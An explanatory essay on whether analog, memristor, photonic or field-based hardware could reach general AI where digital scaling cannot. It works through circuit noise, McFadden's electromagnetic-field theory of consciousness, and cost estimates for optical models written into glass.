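# Could analog or wave-based hardware reach general AI where digital scaling cannot?

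## Digital, analog and wave-based computing

Analog computers represent numbers with continuous physical quantities, such as voltages or light intensities, while digital computers represent them as strings of 0s and 1s. Nearly all artificial intelligence today runs on digital chips, and much of its progress has come from larger machines and more data. Researchers disagree about whether further scaling can produce general AI. Some argue that no amount of digital hardware will be enough, because general AI needs machines that compute with continuous quantities, perhaps electromagnetic fields. Others accept that digital hardware could produce general AI but expect it to become too expensive first. A third group expects digital machines to reach general AI before any alternative is ready, and values analog hardware at most for the electricity it might save.

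General AI means a system that can learn and do the full range of cognitive tasks people can, including unfamiliar ones. This definition depends only on performance, so a machine that computes with light would qualify on the same terms as one built from silicon switches. It doesn't require either machine to have experiences.

Digital scaling means improving AI by giving neural networks on digital chips more computation, data and parameters, in training or in use. A neural network consists of many simple connected units. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another, and training adjusts them. According to Perkowitz in *The physics of novel computation*, training the largest language models takes up to 100,000 graphics processors, drawing tens to hundreds of megawatts.

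The transformer is the neural network design behind today's large language models. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer updates every list with information from the other lists, in proportions it calculates from the lists themselves. After the last layer, the transformer gives a probability for each possible next token.

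In a spiking network, units communicate by brief timed pulses, as neurons do. Each unit adds up incoming pulses until the total crosses a threshold, then sends out its own pulse and starts again. Units that receive no pulses stay idle, which designers hope will save energy.

Both designs rely on the weighted sum, which multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products. For example, the inputs 3, 1 and 2 with the weights 2, 5 and −4 give 6 + 5 − 8 = 3. Matrix multiplication, which Perkowitz names as the main computational burden in training a language model, repeats this calculation for many lists of inputs and weights. Machines can compute a weighted sum in very different ways.

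### The weighted sum in logic gates

A digital chip stores 3 as the bits 011 and 2 as 010. To multiply them, it combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, using nine AND gates, which each output 1 only when both inputs are 1. More gates add the shifted rows of results and pass carries from column to column. The result is 110, or 6. The chip finds 5 and 8 the same way, then adds and subtracts. The work grows quickly with the number of digits. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann counted about a thousand elementary steps in one multiplication to ten decimal places.

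Digital circuits represent each bit as a voltage, which can be shifted by heat, neighbouring wires and small differences between components. To keep these unwanted shifts, called noise, from accumulating, circuits are designed with stricter voltage limits for outputs than for inputs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) gives the example of an inverter, a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Any input up to 1 volt counts as a 0 and any input from 3 volts up counts as a 1, but outputs must be at most 0.5 volts or at least 3.5. If a 0 leaves one gate at 0.4 volts and picks up 0.3 volts of noise along the wire, it arrives at 0.7 volts and still counts as a 0. The next inverter then outputs a 1 of at least 3.5 volts, so the noise is not passed on. A very long chain of gates can therefore be as accurate as a short one, provided that no single disturbance exceeds the half-volt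 margin between the output and input limits.

This restoration requires added energy. As the inverter's input rises from 1 volt to 3, its output has to fall from 3.5 volts to 0.5, so a 2-volt change in input must produce a 3-volt change in output. Resistors and other linear parts cannot do that. The circuit needs active components such as transistors, which inject energy into the system, as MIT's *The Digital Abstraction* (2023) points out.

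Digital arithmetic also has errors. The product of two ten-digit numbers can have up to twenty digits, but a ten-digit machine can keep only ten, so it has to round. Von Neumann treated this rounding as the digital counterpart of noise, and thought the real difference between analog and digital machines was how far each can reduce its errors.

### The same sum in currents

The analog version needs three resistors. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor equals the voltage across it times its conductance, which is the inverse of its resistance. Voltages of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 volts represent the inputs, and conductances of 2, 5 and 4 microsiemens represent the sizes of the weights, so the currents are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 microamperes. Where resistors share an output wire, their currents add because charge is conserved. Conductance cannot be negative, so the resistor for the weight −4 has its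 own wire, and the circuit subtracts that wire's current from the current in the wire shared by the other two. The result is 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3 microamperes, which represents 3.

A crossbar, which is a grid of resistors, multiplies a list of inputs by a whole table of weights in one step, without using logic gates to multiply or add. The currents add where they meet at a junction, and *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of physical neural networks, describes this summing as thermodynamically "free".

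If the middle resistor is slightly off, at 5.2 microsiemens, it passes 0.52 microamperes and the answer comes out as 3.2. A 4 percent error in one part has become an error of nearly 7 percent in the result, because the subtraction removed most of the current but none of the error. Since 3.2 is also a valid value, the circuit can't distinguish a corrupted 3 from a correct 3.2. It therefore can't correct the error, and the next layer of the network takes 3.2 as its input. MIT's lecture expresses the contrast between analog and digital as a formula for two processing stages, f and g, with noise ε₁ entering before the first and ε₂ before the second. An analog chain turns a signal v into g(f(v + ε₁) + ε₂), which still contains both errors, while a digital chain outputs g(f(v)).

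Better parts make an analog machine more precise, but only up to a point. Engineers measure precision in bits, and N bits require 2ᴺ distinguishable levels. Von Neumann judged that an analog machine could reach a precision of one part in a thousand easily and one in ten thousand with some difficulty. He thought one in a hundred thousand was very difficult and one in a million was impossible with the technology of 1948. A digital machine needed only one more digit for each tenfold gain in precision. Components have improved since, but the difference remains. According to *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* (2026), where thermal noise sets the limit, going from 8-bit to 16-bit addition takes 65,536 times the resources in an analog circuit and twice the resources in a digital one.

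Neural networks often work well with low-precision numbers, which is why interest in analog computing has persisted. Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, argued that the most efficient computation mixes analog and digital and spreads the information over many wires, each of moderate precision. *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* illustrates this with a circuit that counts 4,096 pulses. Twelve one-bit digital units can do it, and so can one analog capacitor precise to 12 bits, but the capacitor has to be large and needs amplifiers that use a lot of power. Three 4-bit analog units also suffice if each sends a pulse to its neighbour when it is full. The charge inside each unit is continuous, while the pulse between units is all or nothing. Much of the hardware in this debate also mixes analog and digital, so the label "analog" is not enough to determine how badly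 noise will accumulate in a device.

### The same sum in waves

Wave-based computing is analog computing in which the amplitude (height) or phase (position in the cycle of crest and trough) of waves represents numbers, and interference combines them. For example, three light waves of the same frequency, with amplitudes 3, 1 and 2, can compute the weighted sum 2×3 + 5×1 − 4×2. Each wave goes through a filter that passes a fixed fraction of its amplitude. A filter cannot amplify, so the weights are divided by 5, to 0.4, 1 and −0.8, and the answer is multiplied by 5 at the end. The filters leave amplitudes of 1.2, 1.0 and 1.6. The third path is half a wavelength longer, which supplies the minus sign because that wave's crests arrive with the others' troughs. Where the paths meet, the first two waves add and the third subtracts. Apart from a fixed loss at the junction, this leaves a wave of amplitude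 0.6, and multiplying by 5 gives 3.

The path lengths must be accurate. If the third path is a thirty-sixth of a wavelength too long, the amplitude comes out at 0.68 and the answer at 3.4. An ordinary light detector responds to intensity, the square of the amplitude, so it gives the same signal for 3 as for −3. A reference wave can recover the sign.

Interference also performs only the linear part of a neural network's computation. The network needs a nonlinear step, such as a threshold, between weighted sums. Without it, as Fischer and colleagues explain, the network is equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, however many layers it has. Some materials supply a nonlinear response. Otherwise the designer must pass the signal to electronics, often digital electronics, which requires converting between analog signals and digital numbers. This conversion takes energy, time and chip area.

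### The hardware families

Four families of hardware compete with standard digital processors, or hope to:

- A neuromorphic chip is organised like nervous tissue, with memory beside computation, and may be digital or analog.
- A memristor array is a crossbar built from memristors, components that keep the resistance an electrical signal has given them and so can each store a parameter.
- A photonic processor does part of its arithmetic with light.
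- Spin-wave and oscillator devices use either ripples in the magnetic order of a material, which can carry a signal without moving charge, or coupled oscillators, units that each swing at their own rate and pull one another into or out of step.

### Why digital machines displaced analog ones

Analog computers were once serious competitors to digital ones. *Not Your Father's Analog Computer* (Tsividis, 2017) describes how NASA used them for simulation and, in some cases, flight control. But specialists had to program them by plugging cables into a panel. By the 1960s digital machines offered easy programming, storage and high precision, and could handle a problem of any size given enough time. Manufacturers then learned to put large numbers of digital switches on one chip, but could not yet do the same for analog circuits. The last large hybrid machines, part analog and part digital, date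 from the 1970s. *Implementation of digital MemComputing using standard electronic components* (2023) also lists noise as one reason analog machines did not scale.

Digital computers replaced analog ones gradually. Bochannek (2013) writes in *Why Analog Computers?* that engineers in the 1950s argued hotly over which kind was superior, and that some analog and hybrid machines stayed in use, especially in teaching, until late in the century. He does not regard the outcome as predetermined. One of the old obstacles to analog computing has since gone, because factories now make chips with sophisticated analog circuits by the million. But more precision still takes much more chip area, and a larger problem still needs more hardware or a way to divide it into pieces.

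### Three meanings of "cannot reach"

The statement that digital scaling cannot reach general AI may be a claim of principle, of cost or of time.

The strongest version of the claim, by far, is that no digital machine could reach general AI even in principle, whatever its resources. Measurements of energy use can't support this version, which needs an argument that general intelligence depends on something digital machines lack altogether. The theory of computation weighs against such arguments. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) report in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that analog and digital machines can compute the same things once the analog machine has to tolerate noise.

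If the claim that digital scaling cannot reach general AI is about cost, it means that no digital machine could do so affordably. Whether that is true depends on energy, chip prices, the growth of models and the budget, since a government may accept a cost that a university could not afford.

The claim could be about time, meaning that digital machines would reach general AI later than analog or wave-based ones. Supporting it requires a forecast for each kind of hardware. Evidence that digital progress is slowing would not be enough by itself, because the analog or wave-based hardware also has to be invented, manufactured and trained.

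Writers easily confuse the claim that analog hardware is more efficient with the claim that it can compute things digital hardware cannot. An analog chip that does a weighted sum with a tenth of the energy supports only the first claim, since the digital chip got the same answer.

### What rival hardware would have to show

The hardware must first be able to run a model large enough to be generally useful. Many demonstrations use only a handful of components. Ulmann and colleagues reproduced the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, on a programmable analog computer called REDAC. They used three integrators and two multipliers, and they decline to extrapolate from problems so small. Large language models have billions of parameters, and only tests on a large machine can show whether noise, wiring and heat stay manageable at that scale.

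It also has to save energy at equal quality across the whole system, including memory, conversion, cooling and the digital computer that controls the analog part. Perkowitz gives the example of superconducting circuits, which use little energy per operation but need hundreds of watts of cooling for every watt of heat they give off. Equal quality matters because an analog machine can save energy by giving less accurate answers. When Ulmann and colleagues ran two of their four REDAC problems for longer to get more accurate answers, energy use rose accordingly.

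Engineers must also be able to reliably train the machine or load a trained network into it, and factories must be able to make it in quantity. Digital weights can be copied exactly from chip to chip, but each component in an analog array misses its intended value by a different amount, so the network usually needs at least some retraining on the hardware that will run it. According to Perkowitz, most of the alternatives are still at the proof-of-principle or pre-commercial stage. Existing investment in conventional chips also makes them harder to replace.

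The remaining test applies only to the claim of principle. To pass it, the hardware must perform some task that a digital simulation of the same physics cannot, however many digits the simulation carries. If a digital computer can calculate what the currents or waves in a device will do, and the simulation solves the same tasks, then digital machines can reach whatever the device reaches, however slow and expensive the simulation is. A reader should not count a simulation's failure to track the device exactly as a pass. In the Lorenz experiment, the analog and digital paths diverged after about 0.29 seconds, as expected in a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow until they dominate. Two copies of the analog machine would diverge too. But the rate at which neighbouring paths separate was 0.909 on the analog machine, close to the 0.906 in the literature.

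## The view that general intelligence needs computation in physical fields

The fullest case that digital machines cannot reach general AI even in principle comes from consciousness research. In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, McFadden (2025) argues that general intelligence depends on consciousness and that consciousness depends on an electromagnetic field. He concludes that ordinary computers will lack both, however large they grow.

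An electromagnetic field is the pattern of electric and magnetic forces that charges and currents create in the space around them. Brain cells create one whenever they fire, and doctors record part of it through the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG). In McFadden's conscious electromagnetic information (CEMI) field theory, conscious thought takes place in this field, while the network of neurons handles everything else, such as balance and lip movements in speech, without awareness.

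### From binding to fields

The argument starts from the binding problem, the puzzle of how the brain joins colours, sounds and ideas from different regions into a single experience. McFadden thinks general intelligence requires this joining. A reader of "The sheep are in the pen" knows at once that "pen" means an enclosure, because the whole sentence determines the word's meaning. Someone freeing a rope from a bicycle wheel has to keep the rope, the spokes and the order of the moves in mind at the same time.

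McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, argues that logic gates never join information in a single physical state. An AND gate's output depends on two inputs that arrived a moment earlier, and those inputs may have changed by the time the output appears. The same holds for long chains of gates. When the last gate in a face-recognition program identifies the actress Jennifer Aniston, the first gates may be working on the next photograph. The machine never contains a physical state that holds all the features together. McFadden calls this integration in time, and he thinks neurons that pass pulses along nerve fibres also integrate information only in this way.

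At each point in space, a field combines the effects of all its sources at once. Gravity at any point on the Earth's surface is the combined pull of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun, and the electromagnetic field at any point similarly depends on all the charges around it. McFadden sketches an AND gate that works this way. Each of two transmitters oscillates to represent 1 and stays still to represent 0, and a receiver anywhere their fields overlap responds only when both oscillate.

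Neurons' electric fields reinforce one another when the neurons fire together and tend to cancel when they fire out of step, so the theory predicts that consciousness will accompany synchronised firing. McFadden cites an experiment on two visual areas of monkeys' brains in which slow fluctuations in the local electric field were related to whether the animals perceived a target, but the firing of cells was not.

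The theory also offers an explanation of why people can whistle while cycling but cannot do long division while chatting. Separate groups of neurons can run unconscious tasks in parallel, but the brain has only one electromagnetic field, so two conscious thoughts would interfere with each other.

Engineers take great care to stop the parts of a computer from influencing one another through fields. If McFadden is right, they are removing interactions that general intelligence needs, and adding more gates will not restore them.

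### What a field contains at one point

The comparison between gates and fields favours fields less than McFadden suggests. Fields add, so two transmitters that produce strengths of 1 and 3 at a receiver give the same total as two that produce 2 and 2. The receiver cannot recover the inputs from that total, which is the fault McFadden finds with the AND gate's single output bit. A radio can separate stations because they broadcast on different frequencies, but in his theory the neurons behind one conscious thought fire in step, so frequency could not separate their signals.

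He replies that neurons in different places affect the field's shape differently. But the shape can't be read from any single point. Something has to compare readings from many points, and in the brain that means neurons connected by nerve fibres. The field AND gate has a related problem. Overlapping fields only add, like the light waves in the earlier example, so the receiver has to supply the threshold that turns the sum into an AND.

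The short range of neural fields causes more trouble for McFadden's theory. He estimates that the field of one firing neuron reaches only about 80 micrometres and takes in at most about 200 neurons, so the theory needs relays of synchronised neurons to cover the brain. He uses this need for relays to explain why cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the brain's two halves, stops conscious thoughts from passing between them. But if conscious unity across the brain depends on nerve fibres, it is hard to maintain that fibres cannot bind information.

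Global workspace theory offers another explanation for why people have one thought at a time, which is that many unconscious processes compete for a workspace of small capacity. McFadden (2023), in *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, objects that the theory doesn't specify what the workspace physically is and would imply that the internet is conscious. These are objections to it as a theory of consciousness. A small shared workspace would still explain why people alternate between long division and conversation instead of doing both at once, and programmers can build one in a digital computer.

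McFadden grants that a conventional computer could calculate the pattern iron filings form around a magnet, which the field produces directly. So unless some fields turn out to be impossible to simulate digitally, his claim that general intelligence in principle needs computation in physical fields has to rest on the link between fields, consciousness and intelligence, not on the results fields produce.

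### The proposed hybrid computer

McFadden proposes a computer with three layers, a design he calls "very sketchy". The first layer is digital logic, which runs ordinary programs and neural networks while its components also generate oscillating fields. The second layer contains structures such as resonators and waveguides, where those fields interfere. The third layer uses field-sensitive transistors or other detectors to feed the result back into the logic gates and change what they do. The digital part and the field would then keep influencing each other, as McFadden believes happens in the brain.

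The feedback requires gates that respond to a weak field, and such gates lose some of the noise protection that makes digital logic reliable. McFadden acknowledges that outside signals could disrupt the machine and suggests shielding and error correction, but he does not design either.

The machine also has no learning rule. Digital neural networks learn mainly through backpropagation, which works backward from an output error to calculate how each weight contributed to it. McFadden says it is unclear how a field computer would improve itself and leaves open whether something like backpropagation could emerge in one. He suggests that fields in the brain might strengthen the connections between neurons that produce coherent patterns, but concedes that this would be less precise than backpropagation.

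He also does not say what pattern in the field would represent a rope or a wheel, or how big the machine would have to be. The most informative experiment would compare the finished computer's performance with its field layer on and off, but he names no task on which the results should differ.

### The evolved chip at Sussex

McFadden's best hardware example is a chip that used physical effects its designers never intended. Thompson (1996) describes the experiment, which he ran at the University of Sussex, in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. He used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which has logic cells that software can reconfigure, and he used 100 of them in one corner.

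A string of 1,800 bits determined what those cells did and how they connected. Thompson began with 50 random strings. His computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from combining and mutating strings, with higher-scoring strings more likely to become parents.

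None of the first fifty circuits showed any ability at the task. After 220 generations the best one was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500 it gave a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

Thompson had given the circuit no clock. Each cell reacted in less than 5 nanoseconds, yet together the cells distinguished waves lasting a tenth of a millisecond from waves lasting a millisecond. Only 32 cells mattered. A few of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed those few at constant values.

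McFadden presents this as a likely case of computing through electromagnetic coupling. Thompson named that as a possible mechanism, along with interaction through the power-supply wiring. Later probing suggested that the unwired cells slightly altered delays on neighboring signal paths, but it did not establish how the circuit measured the length of a wave.

The experiment shows that a search can exploit physical side effects that human designers exclude, using very few parts. It doesn't show that digital logic would have failed. Thompson pointed out that the task would be trivial for a circuit with a clock, which could time the waves. The circuit also didn't bind anything into a whole, since it only had to output one of two voltages.

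The evolved circuit was also sensitive to temperature and to its position on the chip. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker. Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip cut its score by about 7 percent, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

### Whether weak fields influence neurons

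Ephaptic coupling is the influence of one neuron on another through the electric field between them, rather than through synapses, the junctions where neurons ordinarily pass signals to each other. Hunt and MacIver (2026), in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, describe a long period in which most neuroscientists dismissed it.

A 1951 experiment did much to discredit field theories of the brain. Karl Lashley and colleagues placed gold foil and metal pins in the visual cortex of monkeys, expecting to disrupt any electric fields there, and found no loss of vision. Hunt and MacIver, who both support field theories, answer that the relevant fields permeate the whole tissue, so metal in a few places would not have removed them. This is a fair reply to the claim that the brain makes no use of fields, but a weaker defence of the idea that the detailed shape of a field carries what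 an animal sees, because the metal must have distorted the field around it.

The evidence that fields can act on neurons is now strong. Hunt and MacIver report that slow waves in slices of hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, crossed cuts of up to 400 micrometres, which synapses cannot bridge. *The goo that binds us* (Hunt, 2026) cites work in which fields of 0.74 millivolts per millimetre were enough to influence when neurons fired. In rat tissue, fields of 1 to 5 millivolts per millimetre shifted the timing of firing by 1 to 3 milliseconds. Hunt puts the accompanying change in firing rate at a few percent.

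Natural fields are in the same range. *Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts* (2015) lists typical strengths of 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre during theta waves (a slow rhythm in the hippocampus) and 0.5 during the faster gamma waves.

Results in living animals are more mixed. *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains alpha oscillations by preferential phase synchronization* (2021) reports that applied fields below 0.5 millivolts per millimetre entrained neurons in ferrets. *Neuronal effects of epicranial current stimulation in macaque cortex* (2025) reports that entrainment rose with field strength under unfocused stimulation but did not depend on it under focused stimulation. In a rat experiment described in *Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (2018), it took about 1 millivolt per millimetre to change firing rates significantly.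 According to the review, the dispute mixes up two effects, because a weaker field can change when neurons fire without changing how often.

Experiments with applied fields, however, show only what neurons can respond to, while McFadden's theory requires the brain's own field to carry the content of conscious thought. The correlation between synchrony and consciousness cannot establish this, because neurons that fire together always produce a stronger field, and the correlation would look the same whether consciousness depended on the field or on the firing. Synchrony alone isn't enough for consciousness, since people lose consciousness in epileptic seizures, when firing is highly synchronised. McFadden answers that such uniform activity carries little information about the world.

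*Coordination of spike timing among the neurons of the cerebellum* (2026) also reports that neighbouring Purkinje cells, a type of large neuron, use ephaptic coupling to align their firing. McFadden holds that unconscious processing takes place only in circuits insensitive to fields, and he counts the cerebellum among the parts of the brain that appear to work without consciousness. The cerebellum therefore seems to be an exception to his theory, unless he can explain why its field effects don't count.

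### Fields and working memory

Working memory, which holds a few items in mind for seconds, provides the most interesting evidence that fields carry information. The exact neurons that maintain a given memory change from trial to trial (representational drift). Pinotsis and Miller (2022), in *Beyond dimension reduction*, found that the electric fields those neurons produce are more stable and carry information about the memory's content. In animals playing memory games, the fields were more reliable than the activity of individual neurons, according to MIT News' *Brain networks encoding memory come together via electric fields*. McFadden sees these findings as a serious challenge to accounts based on neurons alone.

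But comparing the field with individual neurons favours the field, because it sums the activity of many cells and is therefore steadier than any one of them. If 100 neurons carry the same signal with independent noise, their average is ten times steadier than a single neuron, whether or not that average has any effect on the brain. It would be fairer to compare the field with a readout from a whole population of neurons.

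Drift does not rule out such a readout, and *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020) discusses how it could work. If many neurons carry overlapping information, individual cells can change a lot without disturbing the combined signal, as long as the changes lie in directions the rest of the brain does not read. A field might still help keep the neurons coordinated, as Pinotsis and Miller propose, but its stability alone does not show that it does.

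### Hunt's field resonance

Hunt gives fields an even larger role than McFadden does. In what he calls the strong version of his hypothesis, consciousness arises from the dynamics of the field, and neural firing mainly supplies and shapes the field's energy. He proposes resonance as the binding mechanism. A disturbance in the field pushes on groups of neurons that already oscillate at a matching rhythm, and those close to firing may fire and strengthen the disturbance. Slow rhythms also control the strength of faster ones. A theta cycle of 125 to 250 milliseconds, for example, can contain many gamma cycles of 10 to 33 milliseconds, and Hunt believes this nesting links local activity to activity across the brain.

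Much of Hunt's case rests on speed. He says fields travel through brain tissue at about 50 kilometres per second, while pulses travel along nerve fibres at 10 to 100 metres per second. At 50 kilometres per second, a field would cross a 15-centimetre brain in 3 microseconds. Hunt gives 3 milliseconds in several places, so he understates the advantage a thousandfold.

Even so, the fields' speed adds little. Fields in tissue pass through one another and add, so any lasting interaction between them has to go through neurons, which take about a millisecond to fire. Hunt also compares the fields with slow nerve fibres, which digital machines do not have. Signals on a circuit board travel at roughly half the speed of light, thousands of times faster than the brain fields he describes. He also compares a theoretical 10¹⁵ operations per second in the brain's field with 10¹¹ in a high-end digital processor,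 but a single current AI chip exceeds 10¹⁵ at low precision.

Hunt's conclusion about machines is narrower than McFadden's. He suggests that purely computational approaches may be unable to produce artificial consciousness, at least on present computer architectures, but he does not argue that such machines will lack general intelligence. Someone could accept his account of the brain and still expect digital scaling to produce general AI.

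### Whether intelligence requires consciousness

McFadden's argument therefore depends heavily on his claim that general intelligence comes from consciousness. Nobody has built either general intelligence or consciousness, and he says the simplest explanation is that the two are a single problem. He also cites studies in which people needed conscious awareness for tasks with several steps, such as planning, calculation and understanding sentences.

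These studies concern how people do the tasks. As McFadden says, people need to concentrate to do long multiplication, but a pocket calculator does it with logic gates and no binding field. A task can therefore require consciousness in humans but not in machines. McFadden could reply that calculation is too narrow to count as general intelligence, and that only consciousness allows someone to move freely between tasks. That might be true, but it is the claim at issue, and studies of people cannot establish it for machines.

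His definition of consciousness makes the argument seem more rigorous than it is. In 2023 he proposed defining a conscious system as one that generates sufficiently complex "physically integrated information" and acts on it. He had already argued that only fields integrate information physically, so the definition excludes digital computers whatever they can do. He acknowledges in the same paper that no theory of consciousness is generally accepted.

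If a digital machine met the performance-based definition of general AI, McFadden would be wrong that digital hardware cannot reach it. He could still deny that the machine was conscious, but only by giving up the link between intelligence and consciousness. Otherwise, he would have to accept that a machine could be conscious without the field his theory requires.

### The rope and the triangle

McFadden gives two examples of problems that he says digital machines cannot handle. The first, taken from the AI researcher Gary Marcus, is how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes. The second is the Penrose triangle, a drawing of three solid beams joined in a way that is impossible for a real object.

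The rope problem combines at least two abilities. One is answering Marcus's question in words, which today's language models do readily. They suggest stopping the bicycle, turning the wheel backwards to loosen the rope, unwinding it, and cutting it if it has jammed. Such an answer may owe a lot to written advice in the training data, but it still answers the question Marcus asked. The other ability is freeing a particular tangled wheel by hand, which requires sight, touch and continual correction as the rope tightens or slips. Good written advice is no evidence of this second ability.

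McFadden's discussion moves between the two. He says, without citing an experiment, that any infant solves the problem at the first attempt, and then explains why a robot would struggle. But a robot might fail because it has poor sensors or too little practice with ropes. Its failure would support the claim of principle only if it persisted after engineers had fixed such problems and disappeared when they added a field.

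The triangle test also depends on what the machine has to do. A machine might recognise a famous picture and repeat that the object is impossible, which would show little understanding of geometry. A better test would mix an unfamiliar impossible figure with possible ones that look similar. McFadden describes the failure of "a basic image recognition system", which might label the drawing as triangle-like and miss the contradiction.

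McFadden concedes that an AI could discover the contradiction by trying to reconstruct the object in three dimensions. Three straight beams that meet in pairs form a flat triangle, whose angles must add up to 180 degrees, but the drawing shows three right angles, which add up to 270. A digital computer can easily do this calculation. The hard part is getting from the picture to the beams and angles, and the only reason McFadden gives for why that step needs a field is that people seem to do it at a glance.

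## The view that digital hardware will become too costly first

On this view, a digital computer could run a general AI but would cost too much to build or operate. The main expense comes from moving data rather than from arithmetic. Conventional chips store a model's parameters in memory and calculate elsewhere, so they have to send the parameters to the processor each time it needs them. Engineers call this limit the memory wall. The engineer Kaushik Roy says that scaling AI sustainably will take hardware that integrates memory and computation more closely, as the brain does (Purdue University, 2026).

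A language model runs into the memory wall whenever it produces a token. Nvidia's B200 AI chip holds 192 gigabytes and reads 8 terabytes a second, so it needs 24 milliseconds to read everything it holds. If a model fills the chip's memory and every token uses every parameter, one user can get at most about 42 tokens a second, however fast the chip multiplies. Operators reduce the cost by batching, or reading each parameter once and using it for many people's requests. But large batches slow down each person's answer, so fast answers remain expensive.

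### A model with 10¹⁸ parameters

In *Physical Foundation Models*, the applied physicists Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the argument furthest. They ask what hardware could run a model with 10¹⁵ or even 10¹⁸ parameters, when today's largest have roughly 10¹² to 10¹³. They expect developers to build such models if the hardware exists, because developers have nearly always found uses for more memory, but they don't claim to know that AI will need them. They also think cheap hardware for huge models would make today's models cheaper to run. Their only argument that general AI might need so many parameters is that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and its neurons behave in more complex ways than artificial ones.

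At one byte per parameter, a model with 10¹⁸ parameters takes up one exabyte, or 8 × 10¹⁸ bits. Reading it once over a connection that carries 1 terabit (10¹² bits) a second would take 8 million seconds, or about 90 days. Wright and colleagues conclude that computers with separate memory and processing are unlikely to be practical at this size.

The 90-day figure is misleading because it assumes one slow connection. A single B200 reads data 64 times faster than that. Holding the model would take about 5 million B200s, which could all read their shares at once, in 24 milliseconds. Wright and colleagues also assume parallel reading in their comparison, where the digital machine takes about 25 milliseconds per pass at every model size.

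The real obstacles are the number of chips and their energy use. Wright and colleagues assume 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation and one operation per parameter, so a pass through the model takes 1 megajoule, or 0.28 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand-token answer would cost about $28. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the energy used for communication between chips. It also holds only if the chips serve more than a hundred requests at once, since five million chips drawing a kilowatt each use about 125 megajoules in 24 milliseconds. However, many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves energy but not memory.

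At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $150 billion. That is a huge sum for one model, but Wright and colleagues themselves cite a forecast of more than $5 trillion in spending on data centres and related infrastructure. Just running a model of this size on digital hardware therefore looks extremely expensive but possible.

### Writing a model into glass

Wright and colleagues propose hardware whose parameters cannot be changed. A foundation model, such as GPT-5, is a large general-purpose network that people adapt to many tasks, so a factory could make hardware for one such model that would be replaced when the next version comes out. Fixed parameters take up less room, since programmable memory cells can be more than ten times larger than read-only ones. The largest programmable resistor arrays hold only about a million parameters each.

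Their main example is a long tube of glass. A panel of adjustable pixels imprints the input on a short pulse of laser light, which travels down the tube. Every spot in the glass has its own refractive index, which determines how much it slows the light. These values are the model's parameters, and the manufacturer sets them once. Light from different spots interferes on the way, and detectors at the far end measure the result for a digital computer to use. The pulse is intense enough to briefly change the refractive index of the glass it passes through, which supplies the nonlinear steps that a deep network needs. A weak pulse would perform only one matrix multiplication.

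Each parameter takes up a cube about one wavelength wide. The laser's wavelength is 1.55 micrometres in air but shrinks to about 1.03 in glass, so the cube has a volume of roughly one cubic micrometre. A centimetre is 10⁴ micrometres, so a cubic centimetre holds 10¹² parameters. A litre holds 10¹⁵ and a cubic metre 10¹⁸. Wright and colleagues would stretch that cubic metre into a tube 10 centimetres wide and 100 metres long. They estimate the following for one pass through a model:

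| Parameters | Glass volume | Energy in glass | Volume of digital processors | Energy on digital processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1 cubic centimetre | 0.1 millijoules | cube 17 cm wide | 1 joule |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 litre | 1 millijoule | cube 1.7 m wide | 1 kilojoule |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 cubic metre | 10 millijoules | cube 17 m wide | 1 megajoule |

The energy advantage grows with model size, from 10⁴ to 10⁸, because the glass uses energy mainly where light enters and leaves. Wright and colleagues assume that the number of inputs, which rises from 10⁴ to 10⁶ across the table, grows as the cube root of the number of parameters. Making the model a million times larger therefore multiplies the glass's energy use by only a hundred, compared with a million for a digital machine.

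These numbers are very rough. At the stated 100 picojoules per input or output, the smallest model would use about 2 microjoules, a fiftieth of the energy in the table, although this error would make the glass look less efficient than it is. Wright and colleagues call their estimates "physics calculations, not engineering designs" and doubt that their energy figures for the surrounding equipment, including conversion, are right even to within a factor of ten. They also expect digital chips to improve by less than 1.5 times a year. If chips did improve by 1.5 times a year for twenty years, the total improvement would be about 3,300 times, which would erase most of the glass's advantage at 10¹² parameters but little of it at 10¹⁸.

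A more basic problem is that the table treats a spot in the glass as equivalent to a trained weight. A designer can choose the refractive index at a trillion spots, but nobody has shown that light passing through them can do what a trillion-parameter language model does. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that comparing analog and digital parameters is partly misleading.

### Digital chips with the parameters built in

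Fixing a model in hardware doesn't require analog computing. Taalas, a Toronto company, has built a digital chip called HC1 with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, permanently built in. Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, told The Next Platform in *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) that a single transistor can store a four-bit parameter and multiply by it. The chip therefore never has to fetch the parameters from a separate memory.

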